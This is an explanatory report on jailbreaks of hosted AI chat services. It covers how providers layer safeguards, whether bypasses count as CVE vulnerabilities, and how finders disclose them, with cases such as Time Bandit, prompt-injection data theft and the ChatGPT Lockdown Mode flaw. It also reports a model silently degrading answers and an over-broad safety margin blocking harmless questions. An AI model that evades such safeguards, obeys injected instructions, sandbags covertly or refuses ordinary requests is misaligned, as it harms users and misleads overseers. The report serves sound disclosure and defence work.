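# Policy-bypass weaknesses in hosted AI chat services: what they are, how they are disclosed and what an advisory proves

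## How chat services enforce their rules and how software flaws are reported

A policy bypass, commonly called a jailbreak, is input that makes an AI chat service produce content or carry out a task that its provider's rules forbid. The provider is the company that runs the service, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. People use these services through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), while the model stays on computers that the provider controls. In a bypass, the user is trying to get around the rules, whereas in a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the interests of its user or operator.

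Since 2025, some finders (the people or groups who discover such flaws) have reported bypasses through the software industry's channels for security bugs. In January 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body that handles reports of software vulnerabilities, published a formal notice about a bypass of ChatGPT. Engineers designed these channels for products that have version numbers, defects a programmer can locate and patches users can install. Hosted chat services work differently, which causes most of the difficulty in reporting a bypass.

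### One request through a chat service

A provider's published rules, called its usage policy, determine whether a user may ask its chat service for, say, code that exploits a flaw in another company's software. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "malicious or abusive cyber activity", weapons development and fraud, among other things. They also forbid circumventing safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing", so a finder who probes ChatGPT without permission breaks the rules even with good intentions. A written policy can't block requests by itself, so providers enforce it with safeguards, and they use several because none is reliable alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this "defense in depth", a term from security engineering.

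The model receives the user's message after a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the operator, whoever built the product. The operator may be the provider or a business that rents the model through the API. A bank, for example, might tell the model to discuss only bank accounts. Providers train their models to rank these instructions above the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, gives a resistance rate of 99.99% in tests where a user tried to override them. The system prompt is still only text that the model reads, and it need not be secret. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not treat their disclosure as a security risk.

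The next safeguard is the model's own learned tendency to decline. In refusal training, the provider shows the model many forbidden requests and reinforces safe responses. It often adds adversarial training, in which automated attackers generate bypass attempts for the model to learn from. OpenAI measured the result with a fixed set of such attempts. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of those concerning cybersecurity, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one high-risk biology category, the figures were 97.3% and 5.8%. The comparison favors the newer model because the attackers had built the prompts to defeat earlier ones, as OpenAI acknowledges. The figures also describe the model alone, with the service's other safeguards switched off. Refusal training shifts probabilities across the whole network and produces no list of banned requests that an engineer could correct.

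The provider runs classifiers alongside the model. These are separate, usually smaller models that screen requests, answers or both. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower reasoning model identifies the kind of threat the answer poses and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. When they resemble the pattern that precedes harmful output, the service stops showing the text to the user until a second check clears it. Anthropic's classifiers for its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and search results, so words the user never typed can trigger a block.

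Every classifier makes mistakes, and the provider has to choose whether to err towards blocking harmless requests or allowing harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, than for any earlier model. Harmless questions were affected immediately. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist triggered the biology safeguards by typing "What is protein?"

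A provider may reroute a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, on the reasoning that a less capable model can do less damage. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how this currently works. A request for exploit code, like the one in the example, goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and most flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice, the answer is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Anthropic does not reroute attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Businesses on the API have to set up rerouting themselves; until they do, a blocked request returns a stop reason and no answer. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead described a pause for extra checks and an optional retry on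 a faster, less capable model.

The last layer of enforcement is monitoring accounts over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag suspicious activity and trained staff who then read the flagged conversation in context. Staff may dismiss the flag, escalate the case or ban the user, who can appeal. Short of a ban, OpenAI can apply stricter blocking to an account or restrict its access to the most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an API customer that does not label its individual end users may temporarily lose access for the whole organisation when one of them crosses the threshold. A user whose bypass gets past the model and its classifiers can therefore still lose the account, but may already have the answer by then.

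### Why a hosted service is a moving target

The provider can change any of these layers at any time, for everyone, without a download or a new product name. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers may change in response to feedback, and it loosened one of them in August 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that far fewer harmless biology questions now trigger that classifier than at launch. The question about protein had begun to get a normal answer within days. Anthropic announced the August change, but users depend on the provider to disclose such changes. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately degraded answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without notifying the people asking. Understanding AI reported that Anthropic replaced this with visible rerouting after an outcry.

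Users also often cannot tell which version answered them. In Fable 5's first days, even professional testers could not readily tell whether they had the full model or a lesser one under the same name, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's apps now label rerouted answers, but a model's name does not show which classifiers were in force that day. Developers who call a model through an API may be using an alias, a name that the provider can point at different models. According to OpenAI's documentation, an alias's target can change and depends on the customer's access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra behaving more cautiously for accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk, so two people who send it identical text may be testing different things.

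The same input can produce different answers even when no layer of the service has changed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the service normally picks among the likely ones at random, so the model may refuse one attempt and comply with the next. A bypass therefore has a success rate, the share of attempts in which it works by some stated test. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance. OpenAI accounts for this in its tests with attackers that adapt over several turns. When the attacker is allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. For anyone checking a report, a few failed attempts are likewise weak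 evidence that a bypass has stopped working.

### How an ordinary software bug gets reported

Conventional software has an established process for handling flaws. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides it into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. A minor bug in curl, a free program and code library that other software uses to transfer data over the internet, shows how the process works when nothing goes wrong.

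When a program opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, a digital document used to prove its identity. The program should check that the certificate belongs to the site it meant to reach. From version 7.81.0 onwards, curl had a mistake in this kind of check. A finder reported it through HackerOne, a company that passes bug reports to software makers. Curl's developers, called the vendor in security reporting, confirmed the flaw and fixed it in version 8.21.0. On 24 June 2026, curl published the details as CVE-2026-12064, with a severity of "Low".

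That identifier comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly known vulnerability in particular products one standard number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Authorised organisations, including many vendors, assign the numbers. The curl record also cites CWE-297, which covers certificates that do not match the host. CWE-297 is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities.

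Many records rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. The questions cover how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attack needs an account or a victim's cooperation, and how badly it harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system. The GCVE database lists such a rating for another curl certificate bug, CVE-2025-14819. Under that rating, an attacker needs no privileges but does need a user to take some action, and a successful attack seriously harms confidentiality but does not affect integrity or availability.

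An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw, whom it affects and what has been done about it. curl's advisory lists the affected releases, the first fixed release, and the exact source code changes that introduced and removed the bug. Software can read much of it, so a company can automatically scan its own machines for affected versions. In July 2026, the American agencies CISA and NSA, with partners abroad, recommended a standard machine-readable format for advisories in guidance for online service providers as well as software makers, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

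Publication does not protect anyone who has not installed the fix. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, packages curl for its users, and Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* has a table showing the status of a third curl bug in each release. The newer branches have the corrected package, but two older ones remain vulnerable, with a note that the issue is minor. An administrator can compare the version installed on a machine with the table to see whether that machine is vulnerable.

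Publishing a flaw helps attackers until people have patched it, so under coordinated disclosure the finder tells the vendor first and publishes later, on an agreed or announced date. If the vendor does not reply, or the flaw affects many vendors at once, a coordinator can step in, such as CERT/CC, which has done this work since 1988. CERT/CC's guide defines a vulnerability broadly, as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". People in the field disagree about whether a chat service's usage policy counts as a security policy in this sense.

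### Steps with no obvious equivalent for a model

Parts of the process for reporting software flaws also work for bypasses. A finder can report a bypass to the provider, a coordinator can pass the report on, and either can publish a notice. Remediation is harder because there is no single faulty line of code to fix. The behaviour arose from training on a vast number of examples, so providers usually train the model further or put a better classifier in front of it. Anthropic chose a classifier in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a bypass of Fable 5. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. This is a mitigation, because the known bypass now fails or works less often but there is no proof that the underlying weakness is gone. OpenAI considers it likely that any model built by deep learning, the method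 behind all current chat services, will have some universal bypasses, which are single techniques that work across many kinds of forbidden request.

There is also no natural way to state which versions of a hosted chat service are affected and which are fixed. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (CERT/CC, January 2025) names a model and reports that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability", but gives no fixed version or CVE identifier. Readers of the curl advisory can confirm the fix by downloading releases 8.20.0 and 8.21.0 and running the same test on both. They can't check the ChatGPT fix this way, because the service CERT/CC tested is no longer available to them.

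Deployment is barely a separate step for a hosted chat service. CERT/CC's guide notes that a cloud provider may be both vendor and deployer. When a chat provider is both, a mitigation can reach every user of the hosted service without the delay visible in Debian's table. However, users have no patch to install and no version number to check, so they must rely on the provider's assurance that the change is in place and that a later update has not undone it.

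Severity scores are also an awkward fit for policy bypasses. CVSS measures damage to a system and its data, but a successful bypass can leave the chat service running normally, with its records intact and no other customer's information exposed. Any harm depends on what the user does with the answer and whether it was already available elsewhere.

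## When breaking a chat service's rules counts as a vulnerability

Organisations must decide that a vulnerability exists before they assign it a CVE identifier, so whether a policy bypass can receive an identifier depends on how "vulnerability" is defined. The two definitions that matter most come from the CVE Program and CERT/CC. They share much of their wording, and neither mentions AI.

### The two definitions

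The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August and bind numbering authorities, the organisations that assign CVE identifiers. Under the rules, a product has a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit a weakness in it with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". This means that secrets leak, someone tampers with data, or the system stops working. The definition also more broadly covers "a set of conditions or behaviors", whatever their origin, that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

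CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure likewise defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviors that let someone violate a security policy, whether the policy is written down or only implied. The cause may be a software defect, a design decision, a configuration, an unexpected interaction between systems or a change in their environment. CERT/CC concedes that a precise definition is difficult and offers a looser one for everyday use: an undesirable, exploitable and probably unintended feature that lets an attacker do things "that wouldn't otherwise be available to them". It also quotes a definition from NIST, the American standards institute, under which a weakness need only be "subject to exploitation or misuse".

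The CVE wording is unclear on whether a vulnerability must satisfy both of its halves or only one. If both are required, a bypass that exposes no data and damages nothing does not qualify. VulDB, a vulnerability database, follows this reading. It requires that someone can use a product in a way it is not supposed to be used and that doing so violates confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it considers this well in line with the CVE rules. If either half is enough, a violation of security policy qualifies. The rules give some support to this broader reading, because their examples of a security impact are more access for an attacker, less availability for the target, "or another violation of security policy".

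The CVE Program leaves judgement calls, such as whether something violates a security policy, to the numbering authorities. An authority must not refuse an identifier solely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI. If it cannot decide after an honest effort, it should assign an identifier so that people have a way to discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

### The argument for counting bypasses

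The argument for counting a bypass as a vulnerability starts from CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability as a condition that lets someone violate a security policy. A usage policy that a provider enforces with safeguards is a security policy, and a bypass violates it. Therefore, whatever condition in the service allowed the bypass is a vulnerability.

Strictly speaking, a vulnerability is a weakness in the service. The text that the user typed is the means of attack, which security professionals call an exploit. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary for security practitioners, follows this usage when it describes jailbreaks as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. Many differently worded prompts might therefore exploit the same weakness.

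A user can break a chat service's rules without defeating a safeguard. A fraudster who asks for a polite business letter and uses it to deceive someone breaks OpenAI's rule against fraud, but no safeguard has failed. A user can also defeat a safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous, as when a student rewords a harmless biology question caught by Anthropic's safety margin until it goes through. OpenAI forbids circumvention itself, so the student would break a rule under its policy whatever the answer contained. That violation follows automatically from getting past the safeguard, so it is not evidence of possible harm. The argument that a bypass is a vulnerability because it breaks the rules is much more persuasive when the safeguard fails and the output is itself something the provider forbids.

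CERT/CC's definition is a reasonable starting point, since the CVE rules contain the same words. People disagree about whether a usage policy counts as a security policy.

### Usage rules and security policy

A security policy ordinarily sets out who may read, change or run what on a system. A usage policy covers much more, including what people do with the results outside the system. In its policy on assigning CVE identifiers, OpenAI (2025) reserves them for technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. Although it calls jailbreaks and policy bypasses "AI model safety vulnerabilities", it does not treat them as security matters and excludes the whole group, which also includes hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

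Some researchers avoid the question by using the word "flaw" instead of "vulnerability". *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) argued that concerns about trustworthiness and bias often lie outside the usual scope of security. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from CERT, proposes a shared reporting system. It defines a "flaw" in nearly the same terms as CERT/CC defines a vulnerability, except that the violated policy may concern safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A bypass clearly qualifies as a flaw. The changed wording is also mild evidence against the argument for counting bypasses as vulnerabilities, because there would have been less reason to change it if "security policy" already covered usage rules.

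The same proposal shows how loosely people use these words. Longpre and colleagues define both a vulnerability and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they give is that security professionals commonly use the first term and safety engineers the second. They also count policy violations as incidents, so the weakness behind a bypass could be a vulnerability under their definition too.

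The CVE rules on physical attacks suggest a way to decide which usage rules are security policy. Someone who can open a computer's case can do almost anything to it, so physical attacks normally do not count as vulnerabilities. They can count if "a specific security feature, supported claim, or policy" protects against them. For example, a device might delete its user's data after several failed logins. If an attacker can get around that defence, numbering authorities should treat the weakness as a vulnerability, because the maker built the defence to stop this attack.

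No rule extends this reasoning to chat services, but the analogy is useful because it focuses attention on whether the provider has built a safeguard against a particular use and publicly claimed that it works. The leading providers run dedicated classifiers to prevent their services from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they publish test results. They usually have nothing comparable for a general rule about courteous language. On this reading, only some parts of a usage policy are security policy, which is easier to defend than saying that all or none of them are.

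### What the user gains and who is harmed

In a typical software vulnerability, the attacker crosses a privilege boundary, which limits what each person may see or do. A user who bypasses a chat service's rules stays within their own account and receives text. They don't see anyone else's files or gain administrator powers. Microsoft has applied similar reasoning in its bounty terms, which typically offer no reward for prompt attacks that affect only the attacker.

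However, software security does recognise some vulnerabilities of this kind. Another example in the CVE Program's rules is a product that starts up only with known good components. The person who defeats this check may own the device and access nobody else's data, but the rules still recommend treating the weakness as a vulnerability. Neither the CVE Program's nor CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability requires the victim to be another user of the same system. The people harmed by a successful bypass of a chat service's rules are usually outsiders, such as the recipients of a fraudulent message.

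A bypass can also give its user something the provider reserves for others. If someone whose account OpenAI judges to be higher risk gets an answer that GPT-6 Astra would give only to a more trusted user, that person has crossed something close to a privilege boundary. Learned behaviour and classifiers enforce that boundary, where an operating system would use file permissions. This fits the CVE example of an attacker gaining more access, and CERT/CC's description of actions that would not otherwise be available.

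How much a bypass matters depends on its uplift, meaning what an attacker gains from the output beyond what was already available elsewhere. If a service refuses to give instructions that any public library holds, a user who extracts them gains access to an output but no new ability to do harm. Neither definition includes uplift, so neither distinguishes a trivial bypass from a dangerous one.

### Whether there is a defect to fix

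NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that AI models should generally not receive CVE identifiers. NVIDIA says identifiers exist to track discrete weaknesses that someone can fix, whereas a jailbroken model is applying its parameters as trained. It suggests asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to one model for an identifier to help users find and remedy it. For almost all attacks on models, NVIDIA answers no to both. It argues that any model people can query without restriction is open to the same families of attack, so a separate identifier for each model would add nothing. It makes an exception for models that an attacker has deliberately corrupted during training, because the altered model is a distinct object that people can track.

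CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in earlier work that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix the problem only partly and either cost money or reduce performance. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 was one such partial fix, and it blocked more requests from harmless users.

Under the CVE Program's rules, a vulnerability does not need a fix. Authorities should assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available, even for discontinued products that will never receive one. The "Independently Fixable" test in the rules is for deciding whether a report describes one vulnerability or several. A vulnerability does not need a faulty line of code either. The rules list cryptographic algorithms that became insecure because computers grew more powerful. Those algorithms contained no new mistakes, but users had to replace them.

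NVIDIA's position also leaves more room to count bypasses as vulnerabilities than its title suggests. NVIDIA compares a model to a database under SQL injection, an attack that sends database commands through a website's input, such as a search box. The database runs the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the website that passed them on unchecked. NVIDIA reasons that a jailbreak likewise succeeds because the surrounding application fails to detect or limit hostile queries, and that any vulnerability identifier should go to the application. A hosted chat service is such an application, and its provider can add a missing check to the model, the classifiers or the accounts because it runs all three.

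In October 2025, the CVE Program's AI working group presented a draft guide on when flaws in AI systems should receive CVE identifiers. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), the group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves. This point is about where vulnerabilities are located, so some bypasses could still count as vulnerabilities of the service.

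NVIDIA's practical point still holds. Defenders can't act on an identifier that records only that users can sometimes persuade a language model to break its rules. That is a good reason not to issue one, even if the weakness is real.

### Whether failure is expected behaviour

Providers expect their safeguards to fail sometimes, and OpenAI considers universal bypasses likely in any model built with deep learning. One could conclude that a failure to refuse is ordinary behaviour, like a spam filter missing a message. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took a related position, replying to one report that the bypass was not an architectural vulnerability.

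One provision of the CVE rules strongly supports the case against counting policy bypasses as vulnerabilities. It says that the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not count as a vulnerability. Antivirus software shows why such a rule is needed. Criminals constantly write malware that existing scanners do not recognise, and if every new sample counted as a vulnerability in every scanner that missed it, the CVE list would fill with entries that described nothing new. Classifiers also detect forbidden content imperfectly, so bypassing one appears to fall under this provision.

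Under the rule's two exceptions, a bypass may count as a vulnerability if the protective technique is "fundamentally ineffective" or if its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. A prompt that succeeds once in many attempts on one subject meets neither condition, but a technique that works nearly every time, across many kinds of forbidden request, is evidence that the safeguard is ineffective against it. The success rate therefore affects both whether a bypass is a vulnerability and how serious it is.

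The provider's claims also matter. OpenAI's published refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra implies that some cybersecurity bypass attempts succeed, so one more success does not contradict it. A technique that reduced the refusal rate on similar requests to almost zero would contradict it. Expecting some failures does not excuse every failure. Software companies also expect bugs in large programs, but they still treat the serious ones as vulnerabilities.

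### Persuading a model and defeating a classifier

These arguments apply differently depending on which safeguard failed. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which distinguishes changes to the model, such as refusal training, from external tools, such as classifiers. The NCSC warns that neither kind is foolproof.

The same network that processes a request also determines whether the model refuses it. Refusal is one of many learned behaviours, and the wording and context of a conversation can outweigh it. When a user gets past a refusal this way, an engineer cannot point to a check that should have run and did not. NVIDIA's description of a model working as trained is most convincing in these cases. The provider can train the model further, but this affects other behaviour and does not prove that a slightly different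 approach will fail.

A classifier runs outside the model, and ordinary program code acts on its output. Engineers can test the classifier alone and replace it without retraining the model. It can fail by labeling forbidden text harmless, which is the imperfect detection that the CVE rules normally exclude. It can also fail because a programming mistake keeps some text from reaching it or stops the service from acting on its output. Such a mistake is a specific implementation flaw that a programmer can correct. If the classifier was enforcing a security policy, the flaw is a vulnerability by almost any definition.

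A user who sees a forbidden answer cannot tell whether the classifier misjudged it, never received it, or was not in use for that account. Some safeguards, such as OpenAI's monitoring of the numbers a model computes as it writes, also blur the distinction between these failures. A finder can therefore show that the service failed, but often only the provider can determine which part did, which makes it hard for anyone else to apply the CVE exclusion for imperfect detection.

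### Transluce's two categories

Organisations can use the software industry's disclosure methods for bypasses before they agree on whether to call them vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute broadly welcomed paid reporting programmes for bypasses, modelled on vulnerability disclosure for ordinary software. Anyone who adopts this approach still has to decide which bypasses require advance warning to the provider.

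Transluce, an independent American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has written a rule for its own work. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, divides what its evaluators find into security vulnerabilities and "behavioral flaws". A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
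- It could reasonably lead to concrete, near-term harm by giving malicious actors "meaningful uplift".
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Traditional software vulnerabilities generally qualify, as does what Transluce calls a "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses. These weaknesses either concern high-priority subjects, such as offensive cyber or biological capabilities, or apply broadly enough to be used for them, as a universal bypass does. Most other problems with a model's behavior or safeguards, such as flattery, deception, manipulation and hate speech, are behavioral flaws.

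Transluce handles disclosure differently for security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws. It will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability before the public and, if the system is publicly available, wait no longer than 60 days before publishing. For a behavioral flaw, it decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice, considering, for example, whether public knowledge would help consumers choose a safer product without much helping malicious actors.

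This purpose explains why Transluce requires a fix when the CVE Program does not. Keeping a flaw secret for 60 days makes sense if the developer can repair it in that time, but much less sense if the problem is an unsolved scientific question. The same purpose explains some surprising classifications, such as the inclusion of sexual grooming of minors among the behavioral flaws. Few harms are more serious, but the label does not measure seriousness.

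The policy requires a fix, which is hard to reconcile with its inclusion of universal bypasses. A provider can often block a particular technique with a new classifier, but nobody knows how to rule out universal bypasses altogether. The policy is consistent only if "fix" includes a mitigation that stops the known technique and leaves the underlying weakness in place. Transluce also relies on its own judgement to decide what is "widely agreed". Even so, the policy takes account of uplift, which the standard definitions leave out, and it does not treat every broken usage rule as a security failure.

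### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions and Transluce's categories to six cases. The entries in the last column are inferences from Transluce's policy, except the one for the universal bypass, which Transluce names as an example.

| Case | Policy or claim at stake | Vulnerability under the CVE and CERT/CC definitions? | Transluce's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal bypass | Usage policy, including rules with dedicated safeguards | Arguable, with a good case | Security vulnerability |
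| One rude answer | At most a rule about tone | No | Behavioral flaw if it is part of a pattern |
| Leaked system prompt | None, unless the prompt holds secrets or the vendor promised secrecy | Usually no | Usually not a security vulnerability |
| Prompt injection that exposes a victim's data | Confidentiality of the victim's data | Yes | Security vulnerability if a fix is feasible |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode flaw | OpenAI's stated limits on data leaving a chat | Yes | Security vulnerability |
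| Voice agents with too few restrictions | No stated rule | Doubtful | Unclear |

A universal bypass has a stronger claim to count as a vulnerability than any other policy bypass. It works on the subjects for which providers have built specific safeguards and made specific claims, and a high success rate helps it avoid the exclusion for imperfect detection. Under its policy, OpenAI would still not assign it a CVE identifier. But if the responsible authority has announced in advance that it will not assign an identifier to a publicly disclosed vulnerability, the CVE rules require a supervising body to decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. Under the same rules, other authorities should agree when a supplier determines that its product is vulnerable, but there is no matching rule for a supplier's denial.

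One rude answer does not count as a vulnerability. Nobody gains access to anything, so there is no security impact. If the user did not try to provoke it, it was not a bypass either. A single answer is also poor evidence about a system that responds differently each time. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, one of the main differences from ordinary software is that a reported problem with a model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. Repeated abuse of users could be a serious flaw in the wider sense that Longpre and colleagues use, without being a security vulnerability.

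Whether **a leaked system prompt** counts as a vulnerability depends on what the vendor promised and what the prompt contains. CERT/CC's *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026), published as VU#383552, concerns an AI assistant that manages people's email, calendars and documents. A researcher at the security company Mindgard found that two of its tools could disclose the system prompt. Another tool gave access to the vendor's internal systems, including a page where an attacker could log in to the back end. The vendor fixed the problems but told CERT/CC that "prompt content is not a secrecy boundary in our threat model".

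CERT/CC listed all of these as vulnerabilities. The four weaknesses in the internal systems have CVE identifiers, while the two prompt leaks have only CERT/CC's own numbers. CERT/CC gives no reason for the difference, but it matches the definitions, since access to a company's back end violates any plausible security policy and disclosing text that the vendor never meant to keep secret does not. CERT/CC does warn that the prompt leaks could help someone misuse the assistant or jailbreak it. And if a system prompt contained a password or a customer's details, disclosing it would breach confidentiality whatever the vendor's threat model assumed.

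Prompt injection fits the definitions more easily than a policy bypass does. Both exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions in text, but in a prompt injection the user is normally the victim rather than the attacker. If an assistant follows instructions hidden in an email, it may use the victim's access to collect private information and send it to the attacker. Microsoft (2025) describes theft of a user's data as one of the most widely demonstrated consequences of such attacks.

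When a bypass exposes someone else's private data, it violates confidentiality and harms another person, so most of the objections to counting bypasses no longer apply. The GCVE database includes a CVE record for a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and discussing code, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The record lists the affected and fixed versions. Hosted services have similar flaws. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident monitor, reports that researchers at Varonis found a way to extract data from Microsoft's assistant through a crafted link. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2026.

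Prompt injection and policy bypass can overlap, as when hidden instructions push a model into producing something its provider forbids. But if users plant the instructions in a document and give it to their own assistant, nobody else is under attack. They are bypassing the rules indirectly, so the case should be judged as a policy bypass.

**The ChatGPT Lockdown Mode flaw** is not a policy bypass, although the headline about it uses the word "bypass". OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, in June 2026. According to The Hacker News, it restricts the network requests that ChatGPT can make, which OpenAI says lowers the chance that a prompt injection will send a user's data to an attacker. In November, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the security company Check Point had found a way around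 those limits.

The mistake was in the code that displays previews of web pages inside ChatGPT. The code isolated the previews from the rest of the application but handled pop-up windows incorrectly, so content could escape the isolation. An attacker could then take messages from a victim's chat, and in the desktop application the victim did not have to click anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September. The case meets every part of both definitions because the flaw broke an explicit security claim, exposed another person's data, and had a specific cause, unrelated to refusal training, that programmers could correct.

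**Voice agents with too few restrictions** are the hardest case to classify. *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025), CERT/CC notice VU#649739, describes a Retell AI service that lets customers create human-sounding agents to make telephone calls. Kriplani attributes the vulnerability to a lack of guardrails, which lets attackers with little money or skill run large numbers of fraudulent calls. The notice lists four other companies with unknown status and contains no CVE identifier. Retell AI had released no statement when CERT/CC published the notice.

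Here the attacker is the customer and the victims are the people who answer the phone. Both definitions allow for harm to outsiders, but it is hard to find a policy that the calls violate. Kriplani cites no Retell AI rule that the calls would break and no safeguard that a customer would have to defeat. One could argue that a calling service has an implicit policy against helping fraudsters. The CVE rules offer some support for this, since under them numbering authorities should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly settings that enable direct exploitation. But fraudsters also use ordinary telephones and email, and few people would call either one vulnerable for that reason alone. The case for a vulnerability would be much clearer if Retell AI had advertised a check that stopped fraudulent scripts and a customer had got past it.

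## How a bypass report travels from finder to provider to the public

A report of a bypass goes through roughly the same steps as a report of a bug in curl, whether or not anyone calls the bypass a vulnerability. Two cases that CERT/CC coordinated illustrate these steps for chat services, because CERT/CC published the dates on which it notified providers. The first is Time Bandit, a ChatGPT bypass that CERT/CC described in a January 2025 notice. The second, published that April, covers two bypasses that worked on several providers' services. In all three bypasses, the user gives the model a misleading context.

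### Finding someone who will take the report

David Kuszmar, a freelance security researcher, found Time Bandit in November 2024 while studying how ChatGPT's model makes decisions. Digitpatrox's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*, a repost of an article by the news site BleepingComputer, gives the fullest account of what followed. Kuszmar contacted OpenAI but could not reach anyone who would take the details. He got a referral to Bugcrowd, a company that handles bug reports for software makers, but decided the material was too sensitive to file with a third party. Filing might not have helped, because the bounty programme OpenAI opened in 2023 excluded jailbreaks, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*.

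Kuszmar then tried the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and other government bodies, but they showed no interest, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. He told BleepingComputer that for weeks he felt he was "physically being crushed to death". In December, BleepingComputer wrote to OpenAI on his behalf and got no answer either. BleepingComputer sent him to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to receive reports and communicate with vendors. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December, between two and six weeks after the discovery.

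This account comes from Kuszmar and from a news site that took part in the events, but CERT/CC's notification date is consistent with it, and other finders describe similar trouble. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, emailed xAI about a universal bypass in October 2025, using the address that xAI gives for problems with its models. The email included screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

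Well-connected finders do somewhat better. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release, and knows people inside the companies. Gleave says the companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable and do not guarantee that they will act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies stay silent because they fear that a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence in a lawsuit. They cite legal scholarship on this general incentive and OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of a bill that would have limited developers' liability. Neither source shows that a company ignored a particular report for this reason, and a small or disorganised safety team could also explain the silence.

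### Reproducing the behaviour

According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC tries to verify a report and decides whether to accept the case before it contacts the vendor. A tester can verify a bug in curl with the right version and input, but a report about a chat service needs more detail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they want to know the model, its version, the user's location and the route of access, which could be a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems in that survey ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

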